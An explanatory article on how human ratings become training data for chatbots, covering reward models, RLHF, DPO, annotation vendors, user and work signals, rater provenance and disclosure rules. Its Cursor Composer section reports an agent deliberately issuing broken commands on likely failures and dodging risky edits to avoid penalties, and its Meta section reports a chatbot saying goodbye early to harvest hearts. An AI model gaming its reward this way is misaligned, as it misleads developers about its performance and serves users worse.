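# Human ratings as training data for AI: where they come from, what raters consent to, and whether their uses can be kept apart

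## How a human rating becomes a training signal

A human rating is a person's recorded judgement of an output or a piece of work, such as a score, a ranking, a choice between two answers, or a thumbs up or down. Developers of chatbots and other large language models collect ratings in bulk and train their models on them. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and after that stage it will continue whatever text it receives. Ratings are one of the main tools for turning it into an assistant whose answers people like. Some raters are annotators, whom developers or their suppliers pay. Others are users who click a button under an answer, or people doing their ordinary jobs, such as a programmer who accepts or rejects an assistant's code. What developers owe these people depends a good deal on how a rating can be used once it is recorded.

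In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert compares two chatbots' answers to a February 2025 request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Answer A is four tidy rhyming couplets about a fish that finds its small bowl full of wonders. Answer B is looser, and its joke is that a fish with a three-second memory finds every lap new. Neither answer is right or wrong, but suppose a reader prefers A, and a program stores the request, both poems and the choice, perhaps with the reader's account number and the time.

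That record has at least three uses. A developer can train a model on it, so that the model writes more poems like A. A developer can also add up a few thousand such records to see which of two chatbots people prefer. And whoever pays the reader can use it to judge a worker. If nine other readers picked B, a supervisor may decide that this reader is careless. If a human poet on the payroll wrote A, the supervisor can use the choice to judge the poet. The stored record can look the same in every case, and its use depends on who holds it and what they decide to do with it.

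### The forms a rating takes

The simplest rating is a score for one answer, say 4 out of 5. A preference label records which of two answers is better, and a graded preference also records by how much. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. The annotators for Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no tie, so they had to favor one answer. Annotators may also rank several answers. Users of a finished product mostly just give a thumbs up or down to a single answer or, with image generators, click on the one picture out of several that they want to keep.

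Developers mostly train on pairs of answers, whatever kind of rating they collected. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* explains that human judgements are useful partly because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people could compare two clips of a program's behaviour more easily than they could score either one, at least in some domains, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. Comparisons also avoid a calibration problem, because one annotator may give a poem a 4 and another a 3 even when both prefer it to the alternative.

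The drawback of a preference label is that it is only relative. An answer can be the better of the two even if it is false or dull. A model can still learn from such a pair, but the label doesn't show whether either answer was good.

Converting other forms into pairs loses information. Developers usually reduce a graded preference to a binary label before training, so an annotator who clicked "A much better" and one who hesitated for a minute before choosing A produce the same label. A developer can turn scores into pairs by matching the highest-scoring answer to a request with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't form a pair because there is no second answer to compare, but a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization can train on such ratings directly.

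Similar screens can also collect choices for different purposes. ChatGPT and Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, have both shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. Lambert notes that some applications use such choices to train future models, while others use them only to compare models.

### From a choice to a score

To turn people's choices into something a computer can maximise, developers usually train a reward model. This second model takes a request and an answer and returns one number, r, which predicts how highly people would rate that answer. The training data records choices but not correct scores, so the scores have to be inferred using an assumption about how they relate to choices.

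The standard assumption comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Suppose each answer has some positive strength s, and raters pick an answer in proportion to its share of the combined strength:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

An answer twice as strong as its rival then wins two times out of three. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so write $s = e^{r}$ and let r take any value. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$ gives

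$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Chess players know the idea from Elo points, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Only the difference counts here too. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself.

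To fit the scores, the developer looks for the reward model under which the choices that raters actually made were most probable. In practice this means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser})\big)$$

with a natural logarithm. The loss is near zero when the model was confident and right, and grows without limit when it was confident and wrong.

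Suppose the half-trained reward model gives goldfish poem A a score of 1.2 and poem B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is σ(0.8), or 0.69. The reader did prefer A, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Differentiating the loss shows that the update should push A's score up and B's score down, each with a strength of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, the probability the model had given to the other outcome. If the update acted directly on the two scores with a step size of 0.1, they would move to 1.231 and 0.369, and the predicted probability would rise from 0.690 to 0.703. Had the reader picked B, the loss would have been 1.17 and the pushes 0.69 each, in the opposite directions, because choices the model rates as less probable produce larger updates.

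In a real reward model, the update changes the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine all its outputs, so it also shifts the scores of other poems that resemble these two. Training relies on this effect because the reward model will later have to score answers that no human has seen.

If seven raters in ten prefer A, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability is 0.7, which takes a gap of about 0.85 between the two scores. The gap therefore reflects only the share of votes, and is the same whether those seven raters mildly preferred A or loved it. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side, which pulls the two scores together. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so the model never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence. They left pairs that a rater marked as impossible to compare out of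 the data.

The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that people's preferences fit on a single scale. If raters prefer A to B 69% of the time, and B to C 69% of the time, the gaps between the scores add up to 1.6 and the formula implies that raters prefer A to C 83% of the time. If they in fact prefer C to A, no set of scores will fit. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this assumption to a merger of fields. Control engineers work with costs, such as energy use, that they can measure and that have a clear optimum. Rewards come from the psychology of learning. Preferences differ from both because they drift over time and depend on context, and some economists doubt that anyone can measure them at all. Reducing them to one stable number made the mathematics tractable, and training can use that number even if it is inaccurate.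 A reward model is therefore better understood as a target for optimisation than as an accurate account of what people value.

The best-known example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team took a version of the language model GPT-3 that they had already trained on example answers, removed its last layer, which produces words, and had it output a single number instead. To gather labels faster, they asked annotators to rank four to nine answers to each request, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per request. These pairs overlap so heavily that when the team treated them as independent data points, the resulting reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team therefore fed all the pairs from one request into training together.

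They also split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of annotators in the group left out 69.6% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted an annotator's choice roughly as well as another annotator's choice did.

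### From a score to a changed model

The chatbot itself doesn't change until the next step, reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. No human rates anything at this last stage. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 requests for it, none with human labels. The ratings affect the chatbot only through the reward model, which lets a limited number of judgements influence training on far more answers than anyone could read.

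Left to itself this process goes wrong. The reward model is only reliable for answers of the kind it has seen rated, and a chatbot that searches hard enough will find strange text that scores well and that no person would like. It may also settle on one high-scoring answer and repeat it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a request x and answers y, the objective is to maximise

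$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that the model in training gives. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The weight β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

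This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as a starting point for their own method. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and π*. The first part doesn't depend on the model in training, and a divergence is never below zero, so the best the model can do is to match π* exactly. The trained model, in other words, is the starting model with every answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

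When two answers are compared, Z cancels, and training multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$. With the goldfish poems' gap of 0.8 and a penalty weight β of 0.5, the multiplier is $e^{1.6}$, or about 5. The table shows how strongly the result depends on β for a starting model that was equally likely to write either poem.

| Penalty weight β | Odds of A against B multiply by | Share of A between the two, from an even start |
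|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 0.1 | about 3,000 | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the model would write the two poems in the same proportion as raters prefer them, 69 to 31. Below 1 it exaggerates the raters' majority, and at 0.1 it almost never writes the poem the minority preferred. The developer who picks β therefore decides how much the product exaggerates a modest preference among raters. The result also depends on the starting model. If it wrote A only once for every ten times it wrote B, a multiplier of 5 would still leave it writing B twice as often as A.

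Real training only approximates this optimum, because nobody can sum over every possible answer to compute Z. InstructGPT's developers used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which samples one answer per request, scores it and adjusts the parameters slightly. They applied the drift penalty word by word. They found that the procedure made the model worse at some standard language tests, and reversed most of the decline by mixing in updates from the original text-prediction task.

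The cycle can then repeat, with annotators rating answers from the improved model and the developer training a new reward model on those ratings. Lambert cites Meta's Llama 2, which went through 14 stages of data collection, and considers ratings of a model's own recent answers, or those of a closely related model, much more useful than ratings of another model's answers. Developers therefore have an ongoing reason to collect new ratings.

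### Training on the labels directly

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution can run backwards. If the best model is a function of the reward, then the reward is also a function of the best model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the troublesome Z(x) drops out, since it depends only on the request and is the same for both answers. What is left predicts the rater's choice from the language model's own probabilities. The developer can therefore skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and minimise one loss over the preference labels:

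$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} \right)$$

with $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

This method gives the same figures for the goldfish example as the separate reward model did. At the start, the model in training is identical to its frozen copy, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then multiplies the odds of poem A against poem B by 5, the factor used earlier. With β at 0.5, the bracket equals 0.8, the predicted probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37.

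Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, in proportion to how wrongly the model currently orders the pair. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the language model degenerated. The weighted method matched or beat PPO-based training in their tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable in training, which helps to explain why it spread.

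In RLHF, a rater's judgement helps train a reward model, which the developer may keep in-house or discard, and the reward model is then used to train the chatbot. DPO uses the judgement to adjust the chatbot's own parameters directly. DPO also makes old labels easier to reuse. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to want to reuse public preference datasets instead of gathering new ones, and they describe how to set up the frozen copy when the model that wrote the rated answers is no longer available.

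### Where the method came from

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out to train simulated robots and Atari players on goals that are hard to write down as a formula, such as doing a backflip. Contractors read a task description of a sentence or two, then compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this was enough for most of the standard tasks, and the backflip took about an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. Earlier researchers had already learned rewards from human comparisons in simpler settings, and Christiano and colleagues mostly scaled up the approach.

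OpenAI researchers then applied the method to text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes an early, close examination of label quality. Annotators agreed with researchers between about 65% and 85% of the time, with the lowest rate for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons. Random clicking would give 50%. Using the majority view of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but excluding workers with poorer agreement did not help. Researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the material rather than careless work.

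By the time of *WebGPT* (2021), a project to train a model that answers questions by browsing the web, checks on annotators were routine. Candidates completed a paid trial of a few hours, and researchers inspected their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves, gave the same ones to every annotator and monitored how often the answers matched. Each comparison took about ten minutes, compared with three to five seconds in 2017. The project used 56 contractors, and the top five supplied around half of the data.

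About three months later, InstructGPT combined all three uses of a rating in one project. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing them partly on the basis of ratings. Candidates ranked sample answers and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. The researchers also scored candidates' written answers to delicate requests from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of 6.

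The team trained the reward model on rankings by those who passed, covering about 33,000 requests. The same annotators then compared InstructGPT with the original GPT-3 on requests from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 when the InstructGPT model had less than a hundredth as many parameters. To check that the model hadn't just learned its trainers' tastes, the team hired a second set of annotators who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

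Annotators were instructed to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final measurement. A ranking from one phase would therefore have been somewhat wrong for the other, even though similar people were looking at similar text. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

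### Human ratings beside other signals in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, developers who wanted a training signal for open-ended answers had little choice but to ask people. There are now several alternatives, and the most successful doesn't use human opinions. When software can check an answer, as with a mathematics problem or a program that must pass tests, developers reward the model for passing the check. *RubricHub* (2026) describes this as a move away from the reliance on human preferences in early alignment methods. It doesn't work for qualities that software can't check, such as whether a poem about a goldfish is charming.

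For tasks of that sort, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference labels and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of supervision. A rubric is a written list of criteria against which a grader marks each answer. Researchers have reported better results on instruction-following from rubrics than from reward models trained on preferences. But much of the work assumes that rubrics generated from a reference answer are roughly as informative as those written by experts in the field. Some teams also generate artificial preference labels from rubrics, and others derive rubrics from people's pairwise choices.

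AI feedback is the more direct substitute for the annotator. A capable language model reads the two answers and picks one, and the later training steps stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, in statistical terms, the developer replaces the probability that a human prefers answer A with the probability that an AI does, at a much lower cost per label. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, gives the judging model a set of written principles, so people define general rules instead of labeling each case.

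*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reviews a comparison between models trained on AI labels and models trained on human labels. Human evaluators had no significant preference between the two for summaries and helpful dialogue, and rated those trained on AI labels higher on harmlessness. The paper also reviews work that attributes many of the gains from AI feedback to using a judge model much stronger than the model being trained. Even if the favourable result holds generally, it still depends on human ratings, because the experiment replaced them with AI labels only for training and relied on people to evaluate the models.

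The published recipe for *GLM-4.5* (2025), a Chinese open-weight model, combines these methods. Fixed rules check the answers that can be checked that way, a reward model trained on human preference labels scores others, and another model writes critiques. Such mixtures are probably typical, though the proportions are hard to establish. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. Lambert, who follows the field closely, writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Statisticians are working on how to combine plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of careful human ones, which would make each human rating count for more.

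The largest developers confirm in general terms that people remain in the process. Anthropic states in its notice on model training that human reviewers judge the quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy of several responses to a request, and it lists feedback and ratings from people alongside Constitutional AI. Anthropic (2026) adds that the training data for some Claude 5.5 models may include users' feedback or bug reports. OpenAI says that the training data for GPT-5.6 included information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.

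Measurement, like training, is splitting between AI and human judgments. Anthropic tests whether its models treat political views fairly by sending them 1,350 pairs of requests and having another Claude model grade the answers. The market for human judgments has also grown. Lambert reports that Arena reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies.

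None of these disclosures gives the number of ratings or raters. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a template from the European Union's AI Act, is the most detailed. It has entries for web pages, licensed material, user interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, and artificial data, but no separate entry for human ratings. Any ratings OpenAI used would fall partly under user interactions and partly under a final catch-all heading, where the company says that it and its vendors create data to improve the models on a wide variety of tasks.

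## Who supplies ratings and what is recorded about them

The vendors in OpenAI's catch-all heading are companies that recruit annotators and sell their ratings to AI developers. Ratings also come from product users and from ordinary work, and the three sources differ in how much is recorded about the raters.

### Annotators hired through data vendors

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the trade from the buyer's side. A team first has to find a vendor that will take it on, which depends partly on connections, because vendors are short of annotators and favour large budgets and famous names. The default contract terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which is probably one reason public preference data is scarce. Lambert also reports that vendors have repeatedly delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial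 action.

The buyer and vendor next agree on the instructions, a long document that covers corner cases and ranks the qualities annotators should look for. For subjects in demand, such as mathematics and code, the buyer has to book annotators weeks ahead. The ratings then arrive in weekly batches. A small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks. Both sides use the first batches to sort out misunderstandings, and the buyer expects to throw away more of these than of later ones, so a first-week annotator's ratings may never be used in training. By the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the ratings keep coming, and Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that no final model used.

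Somebody also has to check the annotators' work. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the usual method is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and compare the labels. This works badly for preferences because two careful people can disagree. Suppose 70% of people would prefer goldfish poem A. In the paper's model, a careful annotator's choice is a random draw from the population, and a careless annotator flips a coin. The careful annotator then agrees with a careful expert 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and the careless one does so 50% of the time. A vendor would have to check about 150 pairs like this one before that gap was twice as large as the chance variation. The paper proposes testing whether annotators are consistent with themselves instead, which can need fewer checks.

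*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the best public view of the whole process. It describes a dataset that the chipmaker NVIDIA released in March 2025, which holds 40,476 comparisons of answers written by 17 models. Scale AI recruited and managed the annotators for general requests, science and code, and a second vendor, Translated, did so for 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree to rate science answers and experience as software engineers to rate code. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-point scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could use a search engine but not a language model.

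The team then filtered the ratings. For each pair, it kept the three ratings that agreed most with one another, and it dropped the pair if even those three lay more than two points apart. Suppose five annotators compare the goldfish poems, with negative scores favoring A, and answer −3, −2, −2, +1 and +2. The filter discards the two ratings that favor B, averages the other three to −2.3 and records −2, "A is better". Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between annotators, a weighted kappa of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which they attribute partly to this filtering. The figure therefore measures agreement among the ratings that were kept and is a poor guide to how far people agree about chatbots' answers.

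The vendor also seems to have affected the ratings. Annotators working through Scale AI mostly expressed a firm preference for one answer, while ratings from those working through Translated clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to judge more strongly, though Translated's non-English requests may also have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality. Anyone who merged the two parts without knowing which vendor supplied each could mistake a difference in training for a difference between English speakers and speakers of other languages.

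### Users of a product

A company with a popular chatbot has millions of potential raters it doesn't have to pay, but they rarely rate. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold on a message to add a heart ("love") reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on these reactions at Meta.

They chose hearts over thumbs partly for commercial reasons. Among new users, an increase of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is only a correlation, and people who give hearts may simply like the product.

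The team built a dataset of a million messages, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation and a label, 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart. There are no pairs here, so the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't apply. The reward model instead outputs a probability p that a message will get a heart, and training minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where y is the label. Under this scheme, a user who read an answer, found it useful and closed the app has supplied a 0. Almost all of the zeros must be silence of this kind. Han and colleagues also raised the share of hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10% so that the model would have enough of them to learn from. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so p is useful for ranking answers but greatly overstates how often users will react.

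The reward model was good at predicting changes in the number of hearts from live users. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained on hearts, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 requests had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts.

For training, the team combined a reward for hearts with two reward models built from annotators' preference labels, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The team fixed the weight for helpfulness at 0.7 and for safety at 0.3, and trained three chatbots with hearts weighted at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. It then assigned users at random to the three chatbots, with at least a million requests for each.

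| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase at the highest weight is solid, but the smaller increase of 9.7% has a confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. The last column shows where some of the hearts came from. Users tend to give a heart as a friendly way to end a chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. The most heavily trained chatbot started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished, sometimes turn after turn. It also became more bubbly, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

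The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom give hearts to a chatbot that has refused a request, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues relied on the annotator-based reward models to limit these tendencies. So the users' ratings supplemented paid annotation and, at least in this design, depended on it.

### Signals from ordinary work

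Users who click a heart know they are expressing an opinion, whereas a programmer who presses Tab to accept a suggested line of code is just writing code. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model, handles over 400 million requests for such suggestions a day and trains the model on what programmers do with them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe this training in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

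Their aim was a model that stays quiet when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Give it a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

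which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The same trick works for any threshold t, with rewards of 1 − t and −t. The reward that Cursor uses in practice is more complicated and takes account of the length of the suggestion, among other things.

There is no reward model in this scheme. The training method, called policy gradient, takes the programmer's reaction as the reward R and estimates the direction in which to move the model's parameters θ:

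$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big]$$

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action (a particular suggestion, or none) and π is the probability the model gave to that action. An accepted suggestion makes the model more likely to offer something similar in similar code, and a rejected one makes it less likely. The average on the right has to be over the current model's actions, so reactions collected before an update no longer fit the formula. Cursor therefore sends each updated model to users and collects new reactions, a cycle that takes one and a half to two hours, far less than a vendor's six-week contract.

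The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed for a given amount of coding (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but programmers were interrupted less often.

Whoever builds the software also has to choose what counts as rejecting a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes some other edit. Under this rule, a programmer who looks away for ten seconds to answer a colleague is recorded as having rated the code as bad.

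Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent, which carries out whole tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The agent also learned two ways to avoid penalties. The team had been discarding cases in which it issued a broken command, so it learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

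According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on customers' data while the "Privacy Mode" setting is on. If the setting is off, the company may store prompts, code and editor actions and train on them.

### What a full record would hold

The provenance of a rating is the record of who gave it, when, under what instructions and terms, and where it went afterwards. A full record could identify the rater by a stable code number instead of a name, provided that someone could match the number to a rater who wanted to ask a question or withdraw. The record would also have to include what the rater used for help and which ratings the developer threw out.

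Scale AI's *RLHF*, a page of customer documentation, shows a sample of what a vendor delivers. The file has numbers for the task, project and batch, start and end times for the work, the request, both answers, scores for qualities such as truthfulness and tone, the preferred answer, the strength of that preference and a written justification. It has an identifier for the model behind each answer but none for the person who chose between them. Scale AI must know more about its raters than the file shows, if only to pay them.

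HelpSteer3-Preference is the natural comparison. Lambert finds no open model with fully open human preference data, but names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent releases. The right-hand column below combines what Wang and colleagues disclose with the fields NVIDIA lists for the published file.

| Part of a full record | Vendor's sample file | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Rating and reason | Scores, choice, strength, justification | Up to three ratings per pair, each with a reason |
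| Discarded ratings | No field | Filtering rules, but not the discarded ratings |
| Who rated | No field | Vendor and entry requirements for each part; countries as percentages |
| When | Start and finish times | August 2024 for the start of the project |
| Instructions | Project number only | Published guidelines |
| Tools the rater used | No field | A ban on language models |
| Terms the rater accepted | No field | A statement that the vendors obtained everyone's consent to model training |
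| Later uses | No field | An open licence |

Wang and colleagues publish far more about their annotators than the companies behind the best-known chatbots do. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and Wang and colleagues break them down by country for each part of the data. The United States supplied 57% of those who rated general requests but only 25% of those who rated code, where India (20%) and Egypt (15%) came next. They also describe how the vendors set pay but don't give a figure.

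Even so, the published details describe annotators only as groups. Nobody outside the project could tell which ratings came from the same person, or check whether a few annotators had produced a large share of them, as five of WebGPT's 56 did. The last row of the table follows from the permissive licence, which lets anyone reuse the data, including commercially, so NVIDIA couldn't tell an annotator where a rating had ended up.

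### When the record names the wrong rater

Everything so far assumes that the person registered to an account did the rating. Data vendors pay according to local wages, so an account registered in Spain or Canada earns much more than one in Kenya for the same task, and this has created a market in accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* is an undercover investigation of that market, covering accounts for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, and for similar companies.

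One reporter, posing as a Spaniard, joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name. He used a residential proxy, which makes a connection appear to come from a private home in another country. The reporters stopped the process when Outlier asked for photo identification. The man claimed to get ten such accounts a day ready for work. In a second test, the reporters advertised for people to work on a European account for 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya answered, and one said the owner of a Canadian account paid 50%.

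The investigation shows that people are trying to buy, sell and share these accounts, but it gives little evidence of how many ratings are affected. The volume figures come from sellers, who have a reason to exaggerate, and when the reporters paid $100 for an account, the seller kept the money and asked for $50 more. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity, looks for suspicious behaviour and deactivates accounts where necessary. One of the Kenyan contacts complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so its checks do catch some people.

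When an account has been traded, the recorded name and country are wrong, and the degree or work experience may be too. The accuracy of percentages by country, like those for HelpSteer3-Preference, therefore depends on the vendors' identity checks, though there is no evidence that traded accounts contributed to that dataset. The record of consent is also wrong, because the person who accepted the terms isn't the person who did the rating.

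A record can also name the right person but misdescribe the work, if that person had a language model do it. The usually quoted estimate comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a summarising task and, using keystroke logs and a classifier for machine-written text, estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated around 30%, and found that asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for instance by blocking copy and paste, cut use by about half.

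Those estimates are now out of date, and newer ones vary too much for any single percentage to be reliable. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people in each group. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk for suspected model use, but could not confirm who had used a model.

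Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) did better on that point in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* by first trying their tests on 211 people they watched in person. Only 2.4% of those people failed, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk, the lowest and highest rates among seven platforms. But the tests are designed to detect AI agents that complete the whole survey, and may miss a person who pastes in an AI-written paragraph. The highest failure rate also comes from a platform in decline, since Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

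All of these studies concern surveys or written text, not choices between two chatbots' answers, so their results don't transfer directly to preference labels. A rater who only has to click on an answer saves no time by asking a chatbot which to choose. But a careful comparison can take ten minutes, and annotators often have to write a justification, which is the sort of text people use a model to write. Vendors screen their annotators more closely than survey platforms do. The true rate for preference labels could be well below the rates in these studies, but it might not be.

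For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowd workers and 44 had seen signs of language models in it. Over half of those 44 excluded the suspect answers, about a quarter kept them with a label, and about 14% kept them without treating them any differently. People who later use data from this last group may assume that all of it is human, although the researchers who collected it had reason to doubt that.

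Some projects openly combine human and model judgments. In the protocol for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, a language model judged answers correct or incorrect before annotators saw them, for pairs with an objective answer. The annotator still read the response in general. Such help can influence annotators, at least on subjective questions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw a model's suggested labels. Those annotators were no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. Recording only that a human gave each label would leave out the model's influence.

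### What disclosure law asks for

Two laws require developers to publish information about their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. The template covers every stage of training, including the fine-tuning and alignment that come after a model has learned to predict text. Its headings are public datasets, private datasets from third parties, material scraped from the web, user data, synthetic data and other sources.

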